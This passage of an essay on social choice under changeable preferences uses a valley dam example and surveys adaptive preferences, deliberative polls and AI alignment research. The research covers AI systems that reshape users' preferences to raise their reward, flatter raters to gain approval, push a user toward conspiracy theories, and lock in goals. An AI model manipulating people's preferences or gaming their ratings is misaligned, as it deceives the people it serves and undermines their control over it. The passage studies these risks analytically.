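| No dam, change Ada and Ben | −5.2 | −2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Under their final tastes, all the residents are glad to have the dam in the second row and glad not to have it in the fourth. If they apply the Pareto principle after the change, they should build in one case and not in the other, but the principle doesn't determine which change to make. The same is true with any number of options, because for every option there is some set of tastes under which everyone prefers it. So if a group may give its members any tastes it likes, "everyone will want this" can be made true of any option,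 and is no longer a reason to choose one over another.

Adding up utilities doesn't help, because whoever chooses the drug's dose can change the totals. The final total is higher for the dam with Cara changed (8.2) than for no dam with Ada and Ben changed (6). But a slightly stronger drug that made the dam worth −3 to Ada and Ben would raise the second total to 10.

In practice tastes aren't infinitely flexible, so the decision depends on how flexible each person is. Suppose somebody wants unanimity with as little effort as possible. The residents would all agree on the dam if Cara moved by 5 units, and on no dam if Ada moved by 6.2 and Ben by 3, or 9.2 in all. Changing Cara takes less effort, so the dam is chosen. But if she were twice as hard to move, her 5 units would take as much effort as 10 from the others, and it would be easier to change Ada and Ben. The decision would then switch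 to no dam, even though the river, the fish and everyone's interests were the same.

Suppose Ada can't be changed at all and the others can be changed completely. Everyone can then agree only on what Ada wants, whatever the options are. This makes her a dictator in Arrow's sense, simply because she can't be changed. People who expect this have a reason to become stubborn, just as people have a reason to exaggerate their stakes when voting power depends on stakes. Those least able to become stubborn are probably children, people who depend on whoever is doing the changing, and people with no allies to remind them of what they used to want. Majority rule at least gives equal weight to the votes of pliable and stubborn people.

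None of this affects agreement that already exists. If all three residents had preferred the dam with their original tastes, their unanimity would have been a reason to build it rather than not. Unanimity is uninformative when the group can produce it, by changing tastes, for whatever it has decided to do.

### Earlier preferences or later ones

The second row of the table looks very different depending on whether we judge it by the original or the final tastes. If we use only the final ones, the tastes the drug produces justify using it. Dai imagines programming a very capable AI to satisfy the preferences of everyone who ever exists in the future it brings about. The AI might persuade people to be more satisfied with things as they are, or even kill everybody and create new people who are easier to please.

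The obvious correction is to count the preferences people have before the change. In 2006, Richard Arneson described a case that makes this attractive. He is married, devoted to his family and friends, and loves philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that will replace all these desires with desires for only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. The pill is certain to give him more satisfaction over his lifetime. Arneson thought that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. The forum essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* goes further and argues that if Arneson prefers not to take the pill, taking it would be worse for him.

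The essay's best argument is an asymmetry between making Arneson take the pill and leaving him alone. If nobody makes him take it, people treat him as he would want throughout his life, and they neglect none of his desires, because the ones the pill would have given him never exist. Making him take it treats him in a way he rejects at the time, however pleased he is later. This is persuasive when only one person is affected, but it doesn't settle whether to build the dam, because leaving the river alone goes against Ada's and Ben's wishes. It does show that drugging Cara adds to the case against building the dam, because she would lose her reasons for minding as well as losing the river against her will.

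Relying only on earlier preferences has problems too. A young person deciding how much to save would give no weight to what they will want in old age. And if an AI counts the preferences of whoever is alive when it decides, its aims will shift as people are born and die. Dai points out that an AI able to modify itself would have reason to fix the date at which it counts preferences permanently, because it could then achieve more of its current aims. The preferences of the people alive on that date would then govern the whole future, which a utilitarian would not want.

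A compromise would be to give both sets of preferences some weight. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew came to this approach while deciding whether to adopt a child, since his values as a parent might endorse a choice that his current values didn't. He argues that a person in this position should think of himself as a collective of selves with different values, which makes choosing for oneself a problem of aggregation. The 2017 draft of his book on the subject separately discusses whether to aggregate the selves' preferences or their probabilities and utilities, a question that also arises for groups.

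Suppose the original and the drugged Cara get equal weight. The dam is then worth −1.5 to her, the average of −4 and 1, so her old attachment still counts against it. But a stronger drug that made the dam worth 6 to her would raise the average to 1. Any fixed weighting has this weakness if a later taste can outweigh an earlier one and somebody can choose how strong the later taste will be. Pettigrew didn't face this problem in his own decision, because nobody was designing his future values to get a particular answer.

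### Preferences held in either case

It seems safer to rely on preferences a person would have whichever option came about. If Cara would prefer a free river both with her present tastes and with the tastes she would have after living beside a dam, the free river is surely better for her.

Bykvist shows that even this can go wrong. In his example, a person has two possible lives, and the numbers represent how she would feel about each. Positive means she likes it, negative means she dislikes it, and zero means she is neutral.

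| | Her attitude to life 1 | Her attitude to life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads life 2 | 8 | 6 |

She prefers life 1 whichever life she leads. But in life 1 she is neutral about how she is living, while in life 2 she likes it, so it is hard to believe that she would be better off with life 1.

With three possible lives, the rule can even run in a circle. Suppose she would have these rankings:

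| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| If she leads life 1 | life 3 | life 1 | life 2 |
| If she leads life 2 | life 1 | life 2 | life 3 |
| If she leads life 3 | life 2 | life 3 | life 1 |

She prefers life 1 to life 2 in both lives, so life 1 is better than life 2. Likewise, life 2 is better than life 3, and life 3 is better than life 1. This is Condorcet's cycle again, with a person's possible selves in place of the voters.

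Bykvist proposes comparing how much she would like each life if she were leading it, and ignoring what she would think of the lives she didn't lead. In the two-life example that means comparing 0 with 6, so life 2 is better. This avoids the contradiction and the cycle. It requires comparing how strongly different possible selves feel, which he considers no stranger than comparing how much two people love their partners. In the valley, though, the drug could again make the dam better for Cara, because a strong enough dose would make her like a life beside the dam more than she now likes her life beside the river. Bykvist acknowledges that his theory leaves open how to treat new desires that somebody creates and then satisfies.

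Another version of the idea discounts any preference that the choice would create. Dale Dorsey's example is Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and is about to take the final tests. She could instead take a pill that would make her prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be imprudent, because her enthusiasm for being a pilot would exist only if she took it, and so can't be a reason to take it.

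Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change*, disagrees, arguing that in terms of self-interest, adapting one's desires to the world is no worse than adapting the world to one's desires. Faith will be equally well off either way, so he doesn't see how self-interest can favour one option. He suspects that readers are reacting to the pill, to how long she has had her ambition, and to the glamour of being an astronaut. To remove these influences, he imagines Riesen, who is about to paint his house white but would come to prefer grey if he thought a little longer. Riesen will be happy with whichever colour he picks. Dorsey's principle implies that it would be a mistake for him to go on thinking, which is absurd.

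Heathwood also describes Steven, who is severely depressed and lives in Fargo, North Dakota, where he will stay. Two drugs would cure him equally well, but one would also make him prefer cold weather and the other warm weather. At present he doesn't care what kind of weather he lives in or will come to like. Steven should obviously take the cold-weather drug, and the only reason to choose it over the other is a preference that the drug will create.

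So created preferences sometimes count. But Riesen had only a passing inclination towards white, and Steven had no view about the weather. Cara, by contrast, has an attachment that the drug would destroy, and one can consistently let new preferences break a tie while denying that they can outweigh an old attachment. Heathwood is also writing about self-interest. Even if Faith has as much reason to take the pill as to take the tests, it doesn't follow that the Air Force may secretly give it to her because it is short of pilots.

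Dorsey's principle needs care when applied to a group, because it could deny a say to people whose tastes are easy to change. If the residents count only the tastes that people will have after the decision whatever they decide, Ada's and Ben's support for the dam counts, because nobody proposes to change it. Cara's opposition doesn't count, even before anyone drugs her, because drugging her would remove it. The residents can avoid this by also counting the tastes people have at the moment of decision. Cara opposes the dam at that moment whatever they do next, and would like it only if they later drugged her. I think any acceptable standard must at least count these present tastes, so that nobody can silence an objection by removing it. Later preferences may deserve weight as well.

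### Sour grapes

Tastes also adapt without anyone trying to change them. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. This is literally a change of belief, but Jon Elster used the story to illustrate changes in taste. In *Sour grapes*, a chapter first published in 1982, he asked why justice and social choice should depend on satisfying people's wants when the options open to them may already have shaped those wants. A utilitarian would see no loss to the fox in being kept away from grapes he doesn't want, even though he stopped wanting them because he expected to be kept away.

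Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. The fox's wants change without his noticing, whereas someone who chooses to give up a hopeless ambition is controlling their own wants. The two kinds of change therefore shouldn't count in the same way, even if both leave the person content.

If people would adapt to prefer whichever option was chosen, their later approval can't show that it was the better one. Suppose the valley builds the dam, and thirty years later everyone there swims in the lake and would be sorry to lose it. If the residents had left the river alone, their children might have grown up fishing in it and been horrified by the idea of a dam. Bykvist gives the example of a philosopher who is choosing between a post in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who would come to prefer either life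 after choosing it.

Adaptation matters more when people adapt to poverty or subordination. Amartya Sen argued in the 1980s that people who have long been deprived learn to want little, because constantly longing for what they can't have would be unbearable. A measure of welfare based on satisfied desires then understates their deprivation. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers but hardly any of the widows reported poor or indifferent health, although widows were generally more deprived. The survey shows people adapting their judgements of their own health, which are beliefs, but lowered expectations can affect tastes too.

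Martha Nussbaum made a similar argument in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She described severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water and felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it differently. Judged by the amount of conflict, the programme made things worse, because the women began to make demands. Nussbaum concluded that governments should secure certain basic capabilities for everyone, such as the ability to live in good health and take part in politics, whether or not people ask for them. Sen agreed that capabilities are important but preferred to leave the list to public discussion.

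Outsiders can take this reasoning too far. Uma Narayan warned against treating women who follow restrictive customs as dupes, since many know what they dislike about a custom and comply because the alternatives are worse. Such women have adapted their behaviour but not their preferences. Elizabeth Barnes has objected to dismissing disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as mere adaptation. Almost everyone's tastes are shaped partly by what was available, so a test that disqualified all such tastes would disqualify nearly everything people want.

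An adapted preference may also be a good guide to what would benefit the person now. The singer who gave up on being a pop star and became absorbed in painting would benefit from paint, but not from tickets to a singing competition. In 2009, Donald Bruckner defended adaptive preferences that people endorse on reflection. This seems right about what to give someone, but it doesn't show that the restriction they adapted to was fair. A woman who has learned to want only an hour's rest a day benefits from getting that hour, but her contentment is no reason to deny an education to her or to her daughters, who haven't yet adapted.

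The same distinction applies to Cara if she has come to love the lake after thirty years. She would now lose something if the dam were removed, and the residents should count that loss when they decide whether to keep the dam. When they were deciding whether to build it, she loved the river, and the prospect that she would get used to losing the river was a poor reason to take it away.

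## When the decision-maker can shape the preferences it counts

Suppose the residents hire a manager to find out what everyone wants and act on it. If she also runs the valley's school and newspaper, she has a conflict of interest, because she can change the preferences she is supposed to follow. She may want the dam herself. But even if she has no opinion about the dam, she has this conflict if the residents pay her according to how satisfied they are, since making people like a bad decision may be easier than finding a good one. An honest count of everyone's preferences would not reveal the problem in either case.

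Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) examines this conflict for AI systems meant to follow the combined values of society. Baum defines manipulation as any action that changes those combined values so that the resulting choice suits whoever took the action. Voting theorists use the word only for misreporting preferences, but Baum's definition also covers genocide, as well as some admirable actions, such as teaching ethics.

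### Who counts, what they value and how the values combine

To combine people's values, somebody has to decide whose values count, how to find out what they are, and how to put them together. Baum points out that people can interfere with each of these steps. Suppose the residents add up their utilities and put the chance of the fish dying at 0.4. The dam's total value is then −0.6, as before, so the manager shouldn't build it. She has at least three ways to get a different answer.

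| What the manager changes | How she does it | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | She includes a builder who is staying in the valley and values the dam at 1 | 0.4 |
| What they value | A newspaper campaign makes the dam 1 unit less bad for Cara | 0.4 |
| How the values combine | She rescales everyone's utilities so that their best outcome is one unit above their worst | 0.11 |

A reasonable person could defend any of these choices, since the builder does live there, Cara might have been too gloomy about the lake, and rescaling is a common proposal. Baum warns that designers can choose an ethically defensible option for an indefensible reason, by working out which one gives the result they want and then citing the principle behind it.

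Political fights over who counts are common. Baum's American examples include voter identification requirements, laws that take the vote away from people with felony convictions, and the Ku Klux Klan's use of violence to keep Black Americans from voting. Many governments have also forcibly sterilised members of groups they wanted to shrink.

If an AI system follows the values of everyone now alive, the most extreme way to change its aims is to kill people who hold different values. Baum imagines a country that builds a very powerful AI system to serve all living people, while another country invests in weapons. The second country then kills everyone in the first, and the system follows the values of the survivors. Past killings have a similar effect. Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nonhuman life and future generations, and without genocide they would be a much larger share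 of the world's population. Counting only people alive today therefore gives those concerns less weight. If the preferences of AI systems ever count too, an owner could give his own views more weight by making a million copies of a system that agrees with him.

What people value can change through education, open debate, propaganda or forced assimilation. Even measuring people's values may change them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites experiments in which people were keener on a medical treatment when its results were given as survival rates than when the same results were given as death rates. People can also be influenced without arguments. The paper cites a Facebook experiment on 689,003 people in which changing what appeared in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed.

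Gerrymandering changes how votes combine. Suppose nine people vote in three districts of three, and four of them want the dam. If two supporters live in one district and two in another, the dam wins two districts to one. Authoritarian governments go further and make themselves look legitimate by holding elections they can't lose. Baum fears that AI developers could similarly use a biased process to claim that society had chosen whatever the developers wanted to build.

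Because Baum thinks ethics teaching should continue, he needs a standard for telling good influence from bad. He argues that this standard can't come from society's combined values, since it helps determine what those values will be. In the valley, people the newspaper has won over may well approve of newspaper campaigns.

He considers three other sources for a standard: the laws a society has already chosen, the principles of a fair count, and ethical theories that don't depend on what people happen to value. He thinks the last is necessary because the first two don't always rule out killing. Democratic laws forbid murder, but a dictatorship's laws don't come from a collective choice. And if only living adults count, a count taken after a massacre still includes everyone entitled to be in it.

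### Six tests for an acceptable change

Societies already change people's preferences on purpose. Kanwal and Tran mention moral education, which Aristotle defended as a way of training desire, and public health campaigns against smoking. The table gives rough judgements of how six possible tests apply to typical cases.

| | Schooling | Cure of an addiction | Advertising | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
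| Consent beforehand | Not from young children | Usually | Rarely | No |
| Approval afterwards | Usually | Usually | Often | Yes, if it works |
| Agreement with higher-order wishes | Unclear for young children | Yes, if the person wants to stop | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| A history the person would not reject | Usually | Usually | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Openness about the method | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Rarely |
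| Reversibility | Mostly not | Partly | Mostly | Sometimes |

Requiring consent beforehand works well for an adult who asks a clinic for help to stop drinking. But it would rule out primary school, because a six-year-old can't meaningfully agree to acquire an educated adult's values. An adult's earlier consent can also conflict with what they want later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it respects an arrangement she made freely but overrides what she wants now.

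In another version of the story, the assistant has learned that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She eats badly without guilt and is truly satisfied. Her approval can't show that the assistant treated her well, because the treatment produced it. Disapproval is more informative, because if people still resent a campaign after it has changed their preferences, it has failed to satisfy even the new ones.

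A higher-order wish is a wish about one's own wishes. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt developed the idea in a 1971 article on free will. A smoker who craves cigarettes may also wish not to crave them, and a treatment that ends the craving fulfils that wish. But higher-order wishes have causes too. Suppose a girl's upbringing has taught her that wanting an education is sinful, and she longs to stop wanting one. A drug that removed her ambition would pass this test because it would fulfil her higher-order wish.

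A test associated with the philosopher John Christman deals with the girl better. It treats a preference as suspect if the person would reject the process that produced it once they knew about that process. The girl might be furious to learn that her teachers had frightened her deliberately, but if they indoctrinated her thoroughly, she might be grateful. The test requires the person to judge the process from an outlook it hasn't shaped, which may be impossible after successful indoctrination. The test can also be too strict. A man who took up the violin to impress a girlfriend may find that embarrassing and still love the violin just as much.

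Openness gives people a chance to resist. Shoppers can discount what advertisers tell them because they know advertisers want their money. But openness counts for little if people can't refuse. Publicly announcing a re-education camp doesn't make it acceptable to send anyone there. Knowing about a method also may not weaken it much, as the research on labelling AI-generated messages suggested.

Favoring reversible changes limits the damage from mistakes, though it also counts against teaching children to read, which they can't undo. A bigger problem is that somebody has to want to reverse the change. If a drug made Cara like the dam and she had the antidote in her cupboard, she would have no reason to take it. A drug that wore off after a month would protect her much better, because her old tastes would be back when she decided whether to take another dose.

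None of these tests is enough by itself, but approval afterwards is the least useful when the decision-maker has an interest in the result, because a successful campaign always passes it. If the manager can choose the test after seeing her campaign's effects, she will probably choose approval afterwards. The residents should therefore choose the tests beforehand and ask someone with no stake in the dam to apply them.

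### A reward function that changes with the system's actions

Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action that affects the state of the world and receives a reward, a number that represents how good the step was. The system tries to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The reward function, which assigns the numbers, stays the same throughout.

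Carroll and colleagues let it vary with the person. Their version, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- a set S of states of the world
- a set Θ of states the person's mind can be in
- a set A of actions
- a transition function T(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*), which gives the probability that action *a* will change the world from *s* to *s*′ and the person's mind from *θ* to *θ*′
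- a reward function R*θ*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for each state of mind *θ*

A state of mind includes beliefs and emotions as well as tastes, so a new reward function can come from new information, a new taste or a bad mood.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Whatever his current state, Bob will be a conspiracy theorist at the next step if the system shows him the theories, and normal if it leaves him alone.

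| | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's reward function normally | 10 | −100 |
| His reward function as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Each row covers every situation. Bob in his normal state doesn't want the system to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them. If he were a believer, he would want the system to show them to him even if he later stopped believing.

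Suppose Bob starts out normal and the system judges each step by the reward function he has at the time. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30, and showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. So the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Over two steps it would leave him alone, because that would earn 20 and showing him conspiracy theories would earn 0.

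Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that such a system could have. The table shows each one's reward function and what the system would do to Bob over three steps.

| Objective | Reward function used | Result for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one he has at each step | Influence him | Often rewards influence |
| Final reward | The one he ends up with, for every step | Influence him | Ignores earlier objections |
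| Initial reward | The one he starts with, for every step | Leave him alone | Can lock in starting preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The one he would have had at each step without the system | Leave him alone | Gives no credit for improving on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The one he has at each step, but the system may not alter how his preferences develop | Leave him alone | Blocks helpful influence |
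| Myopic reward | The one he has now, for the next step only | Leave him alone | Ignores later effects |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Somebody must decide which is correct |
| ParetoUD | All the ones he could have | Leave him alone | May allow only inaction |

Maximising final reward creates an even stronger incentive to influence people than maximising real-time reward. A system with this objective would make Bob a conspiracy theorist even in a single step, because he would then rate that step at 100, whereas in his normal state he rates being left alone at only 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles this objective, because people rate a response after reading it. A model can then earn a good rating by flattering them or hiding information. Recommender systems trained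 to maximise clicks are closer to maximising real-time reward. These comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions about how developers train these systems.

Initial reward protects Bob only because he starts out normal. If he had started as a believer, the system would keep him one and draw him back if he changed his mind. Updating the system's record of his preferences might not help, since he might ask for more of the same. Initial reward can also lead a system to change people in ways they hate. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that follows his initial wish encourages him to become one. He comes to dislike the life, but the assistant keeps him at it because it still follows his original reward function. Natural shifts reward and privileged reward can produce the same result.

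Shortening a system's planning horizon removes some kinds of influence and encourages others. Clickbait gets an immediate response but leaves users disillusioned, so only a system with a short horizon would choose it. This was among YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon makes slower kinds of influence worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a class of simple cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change, optimizing real-time reward always leads to influence over a long enough horizon if average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it.

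ParetoUD is their own proposal. It allows a policy only if every reward function the person could have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU*θ*(policy) ≥ EU*θ*(doing nothing), for every *θ* in Θ

Among those policies, the system must choose one that can't be improved under one reward function without getting worse under another. This allows influence that every version of the person would welcome, but inaction is often the only option left.

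That is a good result for Bob, but it may not be for Diana. She is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want the nudges, but once she has more energy, she wants them even for times when she is tired. Her rewards are the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. So any objective that depends only on the mathematical structure must either leave them both alone or influence them both. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, though some would find the nudges paternalistic.

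One could object that the model leaves out the difference between them, such as whether conspiracy theories are true. Carroll and colleagues partly accept this, but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant for a system that can influence people in many ways. They also acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly express a preference about being changed. The model therefore doesn't separately represent consent, openness or the history of a preference.

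ParetoUD also has a problem similar to the failure of approval afterwards. Suppose Bob wants a fact-checker but would hate it if he became a conspiracy theorist. ParetoUD then rules out the fact-checker, even if Bob would become a conspiracy theorist only if the system made him one. The more kinds of people a system could turn Bob into, the more hypothetical versions of him it would have to satisfy.

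Natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all require knowing what would happen if the system did nothing. Experiments can sometimes estimate this. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study in which some people gave up Facebook before the 2018 American election. They consumed less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. But everyone around them could still use Facebook, so the study doesn't show what people would want in a world without it.

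### Moral judgements that change by themselves

People's answers also vary when nobody is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including dependants, drinking habits, criminal record and years of life to be gained. The study had five sessions spread over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, and six of the cases appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid responses in at least three sessions.

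On average, people changed their answers to the repeated cases between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. They changed more often when the case involved difficult trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight they gave each feature. Models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart, although the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12). Sixty answers give only a rough estimate of someone's priorities, so some disagreement between the models is inevitable, but rough estimates alone wouldn't make the disagreement grow with the time between sessions.

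They then divided participants at the median on each measure of stability:

| | Stable models | Unstable models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unstable answers | 55 people | 153 people |

People with stable answers tended to simplify their decisions over time and rely more on the feature they considered most important. Those who were unstable on both measures considered many features and kept changing how much weight they gave each one.

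AI models trained to predict each person's choices made more mistakes about this last group. Compared with people who were stable on both measures, the error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for two kinds of model trained on individuals, and 5 points higher for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together. Some of the extra errors are unavoidable, because a model that always gives the same answer to a case must sometimes be wrong about a person whose answers vary. But in three of the four comparisons, errors about the least stable group also increased with the number of choices since training, which suggests that their priorities were changing as well.

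We can't tell from the choices alone why people changed. Someone who starts considering fewer features may be tired, or may have worked out what matters to them. Keswani and colleagues think AI systems should ignore changes caused by fatigue but follow a considered change of mind. They think telling the two apart will require asking people for their reasons. The participants were laypeople making hypothetical choices, and two weeks is a short time for moral views to develop.

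A decision-maker with a conflict of interest can exploit this ambiguity. If Ben starts to support the dam, the manager can call the change mature reflection, and if he turns against the dam, she can call it noise. Nobody can tell from his votes alone whether a change was reflection or noise.

### Limits on how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran consider influence unavoidable and want to regulate it. They criticise ParetoUD for recommending inaction too often. Under their proposal, an AI system tries to increase its estimate of a person's well-being within five constraints:

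- Inner coherence limits conflict between the person's immediate wants, practical goals, commitments and values.
- Reflective endorsement limits how much the person would reject what happened when looking back at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the system may move preferences away from where they would be under some baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity requires that the system not be expected to increase errors in the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences.
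- Empowerment under uncertainty favours keeping the person's options open when the system is unsure what they want.

Unlike Carroll and colleagues, they treat beliefs separately from preferences, which lets them distinguish Bob from Diana. Conspiracy theories would probably make Bob's factual beliefs less accurate, whereas a nudge to exercise needn't mislead Diana.

The proposal works less well for tastes. If a drug made Cara like the dam, she could still have accurate beliefs about the river, and she would endorse the change afterwards. If she had been torn between loving the river and wanting cheap electricity, the drug might also make her preferences more coherent. Kanwal and Tran suggest restoring coherence by adjusting goals to fit deeper commitments, but they measure only how much the layers disagree, and weakening the commitment would also reduce that disagreement.

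That leaves bounded influence to protect her. They measure influence at time *t* as the distance between two averages:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(average *θ* under the system's policy, average *θ* under the baseline)

They limit both Δ at each step and its total over time. But an average can hide large changes. If preferences are represented by numbers, and the system is equally likely to make Ben value the dam 5 units more or 5 units less, the average doesn't change and the formula shows no influence.

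The baseline is also hard to choose. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for an AI tutor might be a human tutor. They concede that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's current path involves addiction, violence or discrimination. A limit strict enough to rule out Cara's drug could also rule out a cure for alcoholism, unless somebody decides which preferences are unhealthy enough to deserve an exception. Kanwal and Tran don't claim that their five constraints are uniquely correct, and they leave the distance measure, the limits and the baseline for later work.

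A limit on influence over each person may also be too loose for a group. When the dam's total value was −0.6, raising its value to each resident by 0.21 would have made the total positive. The residents might not notice such a small shift in their tastes, and a cap of a quarter of a unit per person would allow it. Kanwal and Tran recognise that influence becomes harder to control when many people's preferences develop together, but their constraints apply to one person at a time. To protect the vote on the dam, the residents would also need to limit the manager's combined effect on the result.

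## Deliberation as a way of changing preferences

The manager could change the residents' preferences without giving them a chance to change hers. If Ada, Ben and Cara discuss the dam instead, each can try to change the others' minds but must also listen to them. They choose to take part, they can see how the others are trying to influence them, and nobody has decided beforehand whose mind will change. Open discussion among equals therefore avoids the worst faults of the drug and the newspaper campaign.

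Deliberative democrats, of whom the political scientist James Fishkin is one of the best known, think a group should hold such a discussion before it votes. In *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive — It's Empirical* (2025), an interview about his new book, Fishkin argues that people should meet as moral equals, exchange reasons, consider evidence and stay open to changing their minds. Sahrani's master's thesis, *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation* (2025), summarises a stricter ideal from the philosopher Joshua Cohen, in which people must give reasons for their proposals, existing power gives nobody an advantage, and everyone aims for a consensus they can rationally defend.

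In 1986, Jon Elster described the most ambitious form of the idea, in which rational discussion would tend to make everyone's preferences the same, so a group wouldn't need an aggregation rule. This is too much to expect in the valley, where Ada and Cara could agree on every fact about the fish and still want opposite things.

### Agreeing on what the issue is

Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy*, make the weaker claim that discussion can promote the conditions under which a group can make meaningful decisions despite the theorems of Arrow and of Gibbard and Satterthwaite. The claim relies on a distinction List draws in *Two Concepts of Agreement* between agreement on what to do and agreement at a "meta-level" on what the issue is about.

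Suppose the residents agree that the issue is how much of the river to give up for electricity. They then place the options on the same scale, with no dam at one end, the large dam at the other and the small one in between. If each resident prefers options closer to their favourite, their preferences are single-peaked and majority voting can't produce a cycle. Miller (1992), in *Deliberative democracy and social choice*, had already suggested that discussion tends to produce preferences of this kind.

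A large group will rarely get all the way there, so List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, measure how close it comes. They find the ordering of the options that fits the most people's rankings, and divide the number of people it fits, *m*, by the size of the group, *n*:

S = *m*/*n*

With three options, a ranking fits an ordering unless it puts the middle option last. In the valley's original cycle, each resident ranks a different option last, so every ordering fits two of the three residents and S is 2/3. This is the lowest possible value for three options if nobody ranks options as tied, because at least one option is ranked last by no more than a third of the group, and that option can go in the middle. The minimum is 1/3 for four options and 2/15 for five.

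Changing one ranking is enough to remove the cycle. If Cara learned that the large dam would flood twice as much land as the small one, she might swap her last two choices. S would then be 1, and the small dam would win.

But the cycle also disappears if Ada or Ben swaps their last two choices instead, and then a different option wins.

| Who swaps their last two choices | Their new ranking | Ordering that fits everyone | Winner |
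|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | none, small, large | none, small, large | small |
| Ada | large, none, small | large, none, small | none |
| Ben | small, large, none | small, large, none | large |

So a discussion that makes preferences more orderly can still favour one option. Whoever steers the discussion can pick the winner by choosing whose ranking of their last two options to change, just as the chair could by choosing the order of the votes.

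A cycle can occur even when S is high. If 49 people out of 100 have Ada's original ranking, 49 have Ben's and 2 have Cara's, S is 0.98. Yet large beats small by 51 to 49, small beats none by 98 to 2, and none beats large by 51 to 49. Such close splits are unusual. When List and colleagues generated a million random sets of rankings for groups of various sizes, a higher S made it more likely that some option would beat or tie with every other.

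Reaching single-peaked preferences by agreeing on the issue is also harder than it sounds. Sahrani reports that Ottonelli and Porello argued in 2013 that everyone would need to agree on what the issue means and where each option stands on it. People who all say the issue is "sustainability" may mean different things by it. Even full agreement on these points doesn't guarantee single-peaked preferences. Cara could accept that the choice is between river and electricity, and that the small dam lies in the middle, and still rationally think it the worst option because it would spoil the river for very little power.

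### What happened in deliberative polls

Fishkin tests the effects of discussion with deliberative polls. The organisers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for a weekend. The participants talk in randomly assigned small groups and question panels of opposing experts and policymakers. Moderators try to make sure everybody speaks and nobody dominates, but don't push for consensus. At the end, the participants answer the original questions again.

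List and colleagues used nine of these polls, in which people ranked three to five options on a total of thirteen issues. S rose by 0.10 on average, but only on issues that the public hadn't already discussed much.

| Kind of issue | Number of issues | Average change in S |
|---|---|---|
| Little discussed (Texas electricity policies, sharing tax revenue around New Haven) | 7 | +0.141 |
| Somewhat familiar (goals for Texas electricity companies) | 3 | +0.116 |
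| Prominent (the British monarchy, Australia's head of state, New Haven's airport) | 3 | −0.006 |

The largest rise was on tax sharing, where the best ordering of the options fitted 52% of the 132 participants before the weekend and 80% after it. The options had an obvious order, from full local control to compulsory sharing.

List and colleagues also calculated an index that is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen participants have the same favourite, and it fell on nine of the thirteen issues after deliberation. In one Texas poll, 69% of the people with a clear first choice wanted new wind or solar plants before the discussion, and 17% wanted energy conservation. Afterwards, 29% wanted wind or solar and 51% wanted conservation. Opinion had become more divided, but the best ordering of the options now fitted 56% of the participants instead of 41%.

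The reverse happened in Australia before its 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. The number of participants who favored a president appointed by parliament rose from 69 to 209, with most of the gain coming from support for a directly elected president. Participants agreed more about what they wanted, but S fell from 0.83 to 0.78, so the two kinds of agreement are distinct in practice as well as in theory.

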